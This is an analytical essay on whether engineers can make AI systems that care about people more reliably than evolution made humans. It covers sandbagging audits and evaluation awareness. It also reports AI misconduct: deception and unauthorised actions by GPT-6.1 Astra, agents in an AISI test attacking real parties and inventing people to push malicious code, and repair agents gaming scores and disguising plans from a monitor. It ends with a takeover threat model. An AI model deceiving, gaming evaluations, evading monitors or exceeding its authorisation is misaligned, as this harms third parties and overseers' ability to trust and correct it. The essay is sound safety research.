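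Auditors do much worse when the models are hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried to find out which of five models were concealing their abilities. The auditors classified only one correctly at first, and two once they could also train the models. In the first round they raised false alarms about all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were concealing abilities, so a company that released only what they cleared would have released just that one.

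In Taylor and colleagues' study, a red team built the models to fool the auditors, which is probably a harsher test than an honest developer faces. An uncaring system not designed to deceive might be easy to detect, as the saboteurs in the Anthropic test were. But Byrnes expects a capable uncaring system to behave well for as long as that serves its purposes. If so, it would hide its lack of caring without being trained to. The miss rate would then depend on how capable the system was, and might rise with each new generation.

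### When a system recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. This is a particular problem in tests for caring, because if the system recognises the test, the results show only how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching.

In September 2025, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that models sometimes noticed such tests and tended to behave better when they did. In 2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of this evaluation awareness in its own model Claude Mythos 5, which did not always mention it in its written reasoning. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 put such awareness into words significantly more often than earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese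 models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months.

Inspection can partly compensate for a model's ability to recognise tests. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, the model behaved more deceptively. This method gives developers some idea of how much of a model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test.

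Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used readings from inside the model to estimate how often awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The estimate was 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

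Suppose that 43% of 300 clean trials are uninformative because the system chose its behaviour to suit the test. That leaves 171 useful trials, and the upper limit from the rule of three rises from 1% to about 1.75%. This would be a fairly small correction if the uninformative trials were a random selection. But a system is probably most likely to recognise dramatic situations as tests, with their large temptations and high stakes, and the testers most want to know how it behaves in those.

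A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% with an added line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

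The 34% and 7% figures make public league tables hard to interpret. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan found rates of reward hacking from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fable 5.2 was also near the top. A gap that wide probably reflects real differences between the developers, which is good news about how much engineers can influence. But nobody can tell from the table how much of a low rate comes from better motives and how much from recognising the test.

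Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models heeded warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in roughly similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones.

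The explanation seems to be that the models often misjudged what the test was for. When a model correctly worked out that the testers wanted it to heed warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. It succeeded only 22.8% of the time when it thought they were checking whether it could resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, because it then treated the warning as a trick. In both groups, the models were responding to what they thought the testers wanted. For anyone judging the models' motives, this is almost as bad as flattering results, since the test measured how well the models guessed its purpose.

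A study of ten older, mostly smaller models comes closer to the subject of caring. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli reports that Manodeep Ray and colleagues gave models everyday dilemmas and a rule to set aside a value such as sympathy or compassion. They also told the models whether anyone might monitor the answers. Averaged over 32 values, how often a model followed the rule differed between the two conditions by about 5 points for the steadiest model and about 50 for the least steady.

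Ray and colleagues describe a model that follows the rule when it thinks someone is watching and drops it otherwise. Here the model suppressed its sympathy when watched. That gives only weak grounds for hope about what these models do when left alone, because a model sacrifices nothing by choosing the sympathetic option in a written dilemma. A test of caring would have to make kindness require a sacrifice and also convince the system that nobody would ever know.

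### A model that failed its tests

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company's internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and that major developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds.

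OpenAI withheld a finished model from customers because of how it behaved in tests, which natural selection has never done with a mind. The model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains, less likely to stop before finishing a job. OpenAI was giving up something it wanted, so the decision is better evidence that it takes its tests seriously. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. The company planned to look for the cause of the behavior and keep refining the model.

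The case is much weaker evidence about the miss rate. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many faulty models passed the same tests, and nobody has counted them. The faults were also about honesty and obedience. An assistant might well exceed its instructions out of zeal for the user, or might follow them exactly without caring, so the tests don't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra cared about anyone less than its predecessor did.

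A developer can also find bad behaviour and release the system anyway. AISI tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyberattack exercises before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model attacked simulated software suppliers without permission in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have detected that it was in a simulation. OpenAI released the model with its safeguards on, which may have been reasonable, but safeguards restrict what a system can do without changing its goals. The break-even calculation assumes that engineers withhold every faulty system they catch, so each one they release anyway counts towards the miss rate.

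### When the test itself does harm

Engineers can examine a mind before release, but most tests of an AI agent involve letting it act. In July 2026, AISI discovered that this had gone wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge, over 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet, 19 actions in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm in the real world, but said that the margin had been narrow in several cases. (A larger incident the same month, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, also began as a test.)

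The overall rate was 10 in 122 runs, or about 8%, but the models differed widely. Claude Mythos 5 took such an action in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 combined runs. By the rule of three, this shows only that their combined rate was below about 7%, and the limit for any one of them is much looser.

Even these limits are too generous, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort, so there could have been well below ten separate decisions to misbehave. AISI also says the evidence is mixed on whether the agents realised that the people and organisations were real.

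The conditions were unusual too. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent think there was no legitimate solution. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it thought models with alignment training wouldn't need to be told. But some agents did these things even when their instructions were correct and the task was solvable.

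That last point bears most directly on caring. The agents tried to deceive strangers to finish the task, not out of malice in any ordinary sense, and the strangers' interests didn't stop them. We would expect this from a mind with too little concern for others to refrain from exploiting them, but it could also come from an agent that believed everything was a game. A person who lied to strangers in what they believed was a role-play wouldn't count as a psychopath.

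Anthropic's own checks had caught the general tendency. Its June assessment of Mythos 5 compared the model favourably with those of other developers, but reported that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake, and that internal readings suggested it was aware of breaking the rules. AISI still did not expect behaviour this extensive and severe. The evaluators had last considered the risk of open internet access when models were less capable, and had no monitoring that could have stopped an agent mid-run. They noticed the activity only because their general security systems flagged unusual traffic, and then stopped everything within about an hour.

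### How far checks lower the error rate

Inspection and testing probably lower the engineers' error rate, the share of released systems that lack caring. A reduction is fairly certain if developers act on what they find, because even a weak check removes some faulty systems. Checks would fail to lower the rate only if they rejected good systems at least as often as faulty ones, as they did in the first round of AISI's game with models built to hide.

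How much testing reduces the error rate is much less certain. If 10% of designs start out faulty, the checks have to catch 89% of them to match a human rate of 1.2%, and the best tool in AuditBench found 58% of planted faults. A careful human auditor may already do better than that on systems that don't hide their faults. Nobody has a reliable estimate for capable systems that recognise tests, but evidence from 2026 suggests that the checks could miss most of their faults.

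Checks may work better for engineers who need a mind that cares about everyone. People rarely hide that they care more about their families than about strangers, and a system with similarly narrow concern might show it as openly in a test. This is only a guess, because none of these studies looked for narrow concern.

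## Selecting among designs and correcting them over time

Engineers can test several designs, keep the one that seems to care most, find out what went wrong with the others, and try again. Natural selection also keeps some variants over others, but it keeps the ones that leave the most descendants.

*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about comparing evolution with AI training, adds that the two processes give very different amounts of feedback. Evolution's only feedback is whether genes become more or less common. Engineers can correct a system on billions of examples, so the optimist thinks they can specify its behaviour in much more detail. The pessimist answers that this feedback only selects for whatever seems good to the people giving it.

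### How much ten bits of selection can do

Selection can be measured in bits. Keeping the better half of a group takes one bit, so picking one candidate out of N takes log₂ N bits. Picking the most caring of a thousand people, as in the optimists' argument for copying human caring, takes only about ten bits.

Suppose that caring follows a bell curve. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the largest of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations:

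(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For n = 1,000 this comes to about 3.24. On the IQ scale, that would be a score of 149.

Engineers can't observe caring directly, though, so they have to pick the candidate with the best score on some test. If the correlation between the score and real caring is ρ, the winner's expected caring is ρ times its score. When ρ is 0.5, the expected gain falls from 3.24 to 1.62 standard deviations. A team with a perfect measure would get the same gain from about a dozen candidates.

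Adding candidates helps surprisingly little. The best of a million scores 4.87 standard deviations above average on the test, for an expected gain in caring of 2.43 standard deviations. Keeping the original thousand candidates and raising the correlation between test scores and caring from 0.5 to 0.8 would produce a slightly larger gain of 2.59. The same arithmetic explains why evolution produced so little concern for strangers. The correlation between having many descendants and caring about strangers was presumably close to zero, so even strong selection would have added little.

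To turn this into an error rate, suppose a design counts as uncaring if it falls below some fixed point on the curve. The table gives the chance that the winning design is uncaring when the correlation is 0.5.

| Designs that start out uncaring | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1% | About 0.05% |
| 90% | About 70% | About 35% |

The upper row is encouraging. No company can afford a thousand full-sized training runs, but one might manage ten versions of the last stage of training, which would be enough to get from 10% to roughly the human level.

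But the ten-bit argument compares people with one another, and nearly all of them already have social drives. The ten bits are in addition to all the selection that produced those drives. If none of the thousand designs has any source of concern for others, the best of them won't either, and the bell curve doesn't apply. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* suggests that a good future might depend on getting 100 bits of an AI system's goals right. Getting them right by selecting among finished designs would take about 10³⁰ designs. The optimist doubts that the goals have to be so exact, and thinks getting close might be good enough.

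I don't think anyone knows how many bits of information it takes to specify caring. If it takes far more than ten, most of them will have to come from the training itself, and selecting among the results can add only a few.

### When the best score goes to an actor

These figures also assume that errors in the score are rarely very large and are unrelated to how caring a design is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that under roughly these conditions, stricter selection keeps raising the quality the selector really wants, as long as that quality has no upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

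*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the law has only a weak effect if a score's errors are normally distributed, because the score becomes less informative very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the errors follow a power law, so that a few are enormous, the top scores go mostly to candidates with a lucky error, and a higher score can even go with lower real quality. The paper suggests that with such errors it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the score and real quality. Even for a correlation of 0.99, that share is the top 14%.

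The result of selection also depends on which candidates have the large errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which the largest errors tend to go to the candidates with the lowest real quality, so picking the highest score means picking the worst candidate.

AI systems could well be like this, because an uncaring system has more reason than a caring one to try to impress its testers. Suppose one design in 100 is a skilled actor that cares about nobody, works out what the testers want, and scores five standard deviations above average. A team that picked a design at random would get an actor 1% of the time. Picking the best of ten would raise that to about 10%, the best of 100 to 63%, and the best of 1,000 to almost 100%. The team that chose from the most designs would be the most likely to pick an uncaring one, even though a good score might still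 be a sign of caring in most of its designs.

Selecting less strictly is a partial remedy. A team that picked at random from the better-scoring half of its designs would get an actor only about 2% of the time, but it would also give up most of the gain in the table above. How strictly to select therefore depends on how common actors are, which the team can't easily find out.

Selection can go wrong like this without any pretence. *The Standard Analogy* mentions breeders who picked the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop and ended up with aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. Researchers who selected insects for living in small groups got insects that ate more larvae. The optimist in the dialogue thinks the breeders hadn't considered carefully what they were rewarding. That seems fair, but the mistake was presumably much easier to see in hindsight.

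### Breeding foxes for friendliness

The best-known attempt to breed animals for friendliness falls somewhere between natural selection and engineering, because the breeders directly measured the trait they wanted but could influence it only by choosing which foxes to breed. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the experiment in 1959 with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Trut, who took over the experiment after his death, describes its first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

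Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the researchers sorted them into three classes. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class put up with handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined at people. In the sixth generation, the researchers had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs.

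The researchers bred only from the tamest foxes, which in later years were at most 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would come from the genes. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* gives the elite share for the sixth generation, and the other figures are from Trut.

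| Generation | Elite foxes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | 70–80% |

Breeding this strictly applies about 3.4 bits of selection per generation, averaged over the two sexes, so the ten bits from the argument about people would take about three years. A fox's behaviour is also a flawed measure of its genes, since a fox can be calm for reasons it doesn't pass on. Trut's team estimated that about 35% of the variation in how foxes reacted to the experimenter was genetic. If tameness follows a bell curve, the chosen parents would be about 1.75 standard deviations tamer than average, and their pups would keep about 35% of that lead, or 0.6 standard deviations. Gains of that size in each generation are enough to transform a population in a few decades.

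The researchers compared the tame foxes with farmed foxes that nobody had selected for tameness, to separate the effects of breeding from those of farm life. The unselected pups began to show fear at six weeks, and the tame ones at nine weeks or later. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting level of stress hormones was just over half that of the comparison group, and by generation 28 to 30 it had halved again. Trut eventually added a line bred for aggression as a second comparison, according to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*.

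*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) showed that Belyaev's foxes descended from fur-farm animals in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding them in captivity since the late 1800s. Those farm foxes were already unusually friendly, and Belyaev then favoured the calmest of their descendants. Lord and colleagues conclude that he was selecting among variants that already existed, which explains the speed. People often tell this story as though he had turned wild animals into pets in ten generations. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few of them bred and he gave up.

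Trut disputes this account. According to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, she says that more than 90% of the fur-farm foxes were very fearful or aggressive. Both sides could be right about the behaviour, since strict breeding needs only a friendly minority of a few per cent.

Lord and colleagues also dispute the popular claim that breeding for tameness produces floppy ears and patchy coats as side effects. White patches were more common in the tame foxes than in unselected ones (12% versus 1%). But the patches had already appeared in foxes in Canada, and the herds were so small that the difference could be due to chance. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but argues that their test for side effects is too restrictive.

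Selection worked quickly on Belyaev's foxes because some were friendly to begin with, which matters more to engineers than the changes in the foxes' ears. Language models may offer a similar starting point, since they pick up considerate behaviour from human writing. A brain-like AGI without social drives would not, and its designers might have as little to select from as Belyaev did with his otters.

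The experiment provides less evidence about concern for others. The researchers scored how foxes behaved towards people, but never whether a fox would give anything up for a person. Tame pups tested in groups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention. This looks more like what Byrnes calls Approval Reward than like sympathy, and part of the change was reduced fear. Trut's report that foxes she and others raised at home became devoted to their owners is suggestive, but it isn't a test of concern.

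After more than 30 generations, 20 to 30% of the foxes still did not meet the breeders' standard for the elite. That is far higher than the rate of psychopathy in humans, although the standard was high and the foxes' old aggression had disappeared. The foxes also knew nothing about the breeding programme, so they could not act friendly to be chosen, whereas an AI system might know exactly how its developers choose.

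### Repairing a design

Foxes breed once a year, so Belyaev had to wait a year to see the effect of each choice. For humans the wait is about 25 years. Selection also never repairs an individual. If callousness reduces the number of children people have, the genes behind it become rarer, but the callous people stay as they are.

Engineers who find a fault can look for its cause, change the reward or the training data, and retrain the same system. This can take hours or days, although the largest training runs take months. Correcting faults this way also makes the next design less likely to be faulty, which rejecting faulty systems can't do. Suppose 90% of a team's designs start out uncaring and its checks miss one in ten of those. About 47% of the systems it releases will be uncaring. If the team learns enough from its failures to bring the 90% down to 30%, the share of released systems that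 are uncaring falls to about 4%.

Training a system on a detector's output tends to make the detector less reliable, because the training rewards whatever passes the detector, including faults it misses. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 50% as a result, the 4% would go back up to about 18%.

AI systems can now do some of this repair work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten faults to reduce in small language models. The faults included deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

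Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. An agent would read about earlier methods, write a short paper proposing a new one, and submit its code to an automated monitor. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's results and continued until they stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

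The score combined three to five tests of the same fault, and it fell to zero if the model failed to improve on any one of them. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top method improved the model's results on another test the agents had never seen. The improvements also persisted in larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The variety of tests seems to have mattered, because when the agents worked on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

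Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods differed only through random scoring error, the top score would be 2.6 standard deviations too high, by the formula for the largest of n draws. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

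The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent tried to exploit the same randomness by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. Others wrote training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. Still, a team that hands its repairs over to AI agents has to worry about the agents' motives as well as those of the model being repaired.

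In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. After Sonnet 5 had made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This is an impressive result for so little time, and natural selection has no comparable process.

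But in two of the runs on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would last through a lot of further training by reward on other tasks.

They point out that agents can't work on a fault that has no test, and that some faults may only appear over days of work, which would make each attempt slow and expensive. A lack of concern for others has both problems. All ten faults in the study were kinds of behaviour, and a model could stop deceiving people in the tests without coming to care about people.

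### A failure without a second try

Engineers can repair a system only if they survive its failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, think the engineers will eventually lose their advantage for this reason. While AI systems are too weak to overpower people, developers can make mistakes and learn from them. At some point a system will be strong enough to overpower people if it tries. If that system doesn't care about people, nobody will be left to retrain it, and everything the developers know will have come from weaker systems in a different situation.

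If a team gets a design right half the time and can tell when it has, its chance of succeeding within ten tries is 99.9%. If only the first try counts, its chance is 50%. Evolution was never limited to one try, because no single callous person could end the human species, so it could go on producing callous people indefinitely.

The usual reply is that developers will gain experience as systems become more capable. Nobody will go straight from today's systems to an unstoppable one, and the developers of each new system will have spent months finding and correcting faults in one that was nearly as capable. The researcher Quintin Pope argues for this kind of continuity in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, where he says that a system could transform the world and still be worse than people at some things. If he is right, the first serious failure might be a partial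 one that people could survive and study.

Human abilities took off quite suddenly by evolutionary standards, which some people take as evidence that AI abilities won't rise gradually. Pope disagrees in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities leap ahead of the methods that kept it safe.) He argues that for most of our history people could pass on very little of what they learned in a lifetime, and that progress took off once culture let them pass on much more. AI developers already pass on data, code and methods from one system to the next, so there is no similar bottleneck left to remove.

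This is a good answer to the analogy with evolution, but it requires more than gradual progress. Experience also has to keep up with the models' capabilities. It didn't in AISI's cybersecurity evaluation, where the evaluators relied on a view of the risks from when models were less capable. They could change their methods afterwards, so this failure also allowed a second try.

The underlying disagreement is about how closely the last system people can correct will resemble the first one they can't. If the two systems have similar faults and show them in similar ways, years of repairing earlier systems should help a great deal. But if Byrnes is right that an uncaring system would behave well until it could gain by doing otherwise, engineers would never have seen the worst fault, because no earlier system could have gained by showing it. Even very gradual progress would then give them no practice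 in repairing it.

Selection and repair together probably lower the engineers' error rate for systems that people can still correct. I'm fairly confident of this where faults show up in behaviour and the engineers don't select too hard on one score. If some designs are good at faking care, hard selection could raise the rate. For the first system too powerful to correct, repair lowers the rate only as far as lessons from weaker systems carry over, and nobody knows how far that is. Engineers who want a mind that cares about everyone can select for that trait, which evolution never did, so their error rate should fall for this goal too. But they would first need a test for such wide concern.

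## What evolution's long track record is worth

Engineers can change a faulty design much faster than evolution can, but evolution has had much longer to refine caring. Mammals have fed and protected their young for well over 100 million years, and some people suspect that human compassion grew out of the same parental instincts. Over that time, selection has had many chances to remove versions of caring that broke down easily.

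The other benefit is knowledge. Billions of people have lived with human social drives, so researchers can estimate how often caring is missing and describe how people who lack it behave. Societies have also had thousands of years to adapt their laws, policing and gossip to such people.

Refinement lowers the share of minds that lack caring. Even without changing that share, knowledge gives a judge a rough idea of its size and helps everyone else limit the harm. The engineers of a new kind of mind start with very little of either. Language models are beginning to build a track record, but developers keep replacing the models, and so far the record covers systems with little power over people.

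### How development copes with disturbance

People differ in their genes and their childhoods, yet nearly all of them grow ten fingers and learn to talk. The biologist Conrad Waddington called this reliability canalization, meaning that development reaches the same result despite differences in genes and surroundings. The usual explanation is that when selection favours one outcome for long enough, it also favours genes that make the outcome harder to disturb.

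Canalization is easiest to see when it breaks down. Waddington exposed fruit flies to heat, and some of them grew wings without the usual crossveins. He bred from these flies until their descendants lacked the veins even without the heat, so the original flies must already have carried genetic differences that normal development had hidden. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* gives another example, from mice with a mutation called *Tabby*. Ordinary mice almost always have 18 or 19 whiskers of a certain type on each side of the snout, while *Tabby* mice have anywhere from 12 to 20. The mutation lowers the number of whiskers and makes it much less predictable.

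Caring may be canalized too, but the evidence for canalization in general is thinner than these examples suggest. According to *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis*, nobody had shown that any particular gene product makes an organism more robust to naturally occurring mutations than it would be without that product. *Canalization of the Polygenic Risk for Common Diseases and Traits* says there is little evidence on how common or important canalization is. Any buffering of caring must also be incomplete, since genetic differences account for roughly half of the variation in psychopathic traits.

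### What happened to children from Romanian orphanages

Romanian orphanages in the late twentieth century gave many children very little individual care, so their later lives show how well caring survives early neglect. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 Romanian children adopted by British families, most of them from institutions, and 52 children adopted within the UK.

*Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees* (Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter, 2012) reports how callous the adoptees were at about 15. Parents and adolescents each answered 24 questions, for a score between 0 and 72. The parents' ratings averaged 26.1, above the 21 that other researchers have suggested indicates elevated callousness. The adolescents' self-ratings averaged 20.4, below the corresponding threshold of 24. It is hard to know which ratings to believe, since parents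 can't see what their children feel and callous teenagers may not describe themselves accurately.

Kumsta and colleagues defined high scorers as the top fifth of their sample, so the study can't show how many adoptees lacked caring by a fixed standard. It does show that callousness can occur without conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking. Of 22 adolescents whose parents rated them as highly callous, 19 did not have the disorder. High scorers had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the others, although the difference came close to significance (p = 0.08).

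Early deprivation seems to have harmed the adoptees in other ways more than it made them antisocial. Colvert, Rutter and colleagues found in *Emotional difficulties in early adolescence following severe early deprivation* that emotional difficulties increased between ages 6 and 11, but conduct problems did not. *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder* reports that 16 of 144 Romanian adoptees developed behaviour resembling autism, compared with none of the 52 British adoptees. A quarter of the affected children no longer had these features by age 11.

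An experiment in Bucharest gives better evidence about causes. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how researchers recruited 136 children, 22 months old on average, from six institutions and drew names from a hat to decide who would go to foster families. The rest received the usual care, which for most meant staying in an institution at first. Another 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, served as a comparison group.

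*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) examined these children's callousness at age 12. According to the summary in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023), children who had started out in institutions were on average more callous than those who had grown up with their own parents. But a history of institutional care did not predict which children would score more than two standard deviations above the average.

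Foster care made no significant difference to the average score, but children who had received the usual care were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off as those in foster families. That ratio may reflect only a few children, because if the scores follow a bell curve, only about five in 208 would score above the cut-off. The benefit was greater for boys, and seemed to depend on how well their caregivers had responded to distress when the boys were three and a half.

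Pasalich and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of children in orphanages, foster families and other kinds of care. Most found that these children were more callous than others, although many of them showed normal empathy for their age. In one Canadian sample of young women who had been in foster care, 8.5% scored above 30 on the PCL-R, far more than in any strict community survey. Foster care may not have caused this, because children often enter it after abuse or because their parents have problems that the children may inherit.

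Caring therefore seems fairly robust, though a bad upbringing can impair it. The British adoptees moved to homes that the authorities had approved, so their case tests only the effects of a bad start, not those of a bad childhood.

Engineers who copied human drives might give a brain-like AGI excellent training but an incomplete set of drives, whereas the orphans had complete human brains but too little care. Byrnes hopes to understand a fifth of the relevant circuitry, and some of the buffering could be in the other four fifths. A simplified copy could easily leave out backup parts, because they seem to do nothing while the main part works.

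Even a complete copy might lose some of its buffering. *Decanalization mediating gene-environment interactions in schizophrenia and other psychiatric disorders* explains that organisms can become worse at absorbing disturbances when they leave the conditions they evolved in, and an AGI would be outside those conditions from the start.

Reproducing what caring achieved for our ancestors also probably wouldn't be enough. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that there were many ways to achieve the same results without being kind. If so, engineers who want to benefit from evolution's refinement have to copy the mechanism itself closely.

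### Two arguments for trusting a copy

Byrnes distinguishes two arguments that developers could make for the safety of an AGI with human social drives. The easy one is that the system is within the human range in every respect, so whatever we know about people applies to it, including how often they lack caring. Developers could use that rate without understanding how the drives work, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked.

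The hard argument needs the missing theory of how inborn drives and experience produce moral motives, which would let designers choose both to get the motives they want. Byrnes expects that only the hard argument will be available, because an AGI would differ from people in too many ways:

| | People | A brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Body | A human body | Probably not a human one |
| Childhood | Years in a family and a community | Whatever the developers choose, perhaps mostly videos |
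| Speed | Twenty years of experience takes 20 years | It might take a week |
| Intelligence | The skull limits the size of the brain | It could have ten times as many simulated neurons |
| Self-modification | People can't easily rewire their brains | Changing code is much easier |
| Power | Other people can usually resist | It might overpower everyone |

Byrnes's rough estimate is that computer chips operate about ten million times faster than neurons. Even if chips were 10,000 times worse than a brain at parallel processing, an AI running on them would still think about 1,000 times faster than a person.

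This speed would discourage developers from giving the system a human upbringing. If 20 years of experience takes a week of computing, 3,000 hours of real-time conversation with people would add about 18 weeks. A team that insisted on the conversations could fall behind one that had convinced itself they were unnecessary.

Developers also control only the system's early learning. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning after its release, as children do when they leave home and gradually take up habits that suit them. He thinks its inborn drives and the real world would matter more in the long run than its early learning. But early learning could still have lasting effects if the system did something irreversible, or rewrote its own code, before it outgrew its early motives.

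There is little human evidence about how caring would change with much greater intelligence. Byrnes sees no obvious connection between intelligence and caring in people. He mentions two brilliant scientists, the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was by all accounts kind, and the physicist William Shockley, who in Byrnes's opinion was not. Among the adoptees whom Kumsta and colleagues studied, the more callous group had a lower average IQ (89 compared with 98), but early deprivation might have caused both the callousness and the lower IQ. It would be unwise to extrapolate from any of this to a mind far beyond the human range.

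Byrnes's standard for the easy argument may be too strict. Drug trials are still useful evidence when doctors treat patients who are older or sicker than the trial participants. Similarly, an AGI that differed from people only in ways that have nothing to do with caring could fail about as often as people do. But to know which differences those are, developers would need at least part of the theory that the hard argument requires.

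The human record could help AI engineers develop a theory of how drives affect character, because people differ in the strength of their drives, which makes each life a small natural experiment. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes plans to compare personality research with his ideas about social drives to find out why some people become sincere and respectful and others don't. He also points out that a design based on humans lets developers use human experience to predict what might go wrong. They would know to look for callousness and favouritism, for instance, even if they couldn't predict how often these would occur.

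### Caring about those who can't fight back

Nearly everything we know about human caring comes from people who could punish one another. A commenter under *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's work on cooperation to explain why our ancestors became nice. Genes spread locally, so cooperative people mostly lived near others with similar tendencies and dealt with them repeatedly. The commenter doubts that the same conditions would make a powerful AI system nice, because the system would not have evolved among us and would have little reason to expect its choices to match ours.

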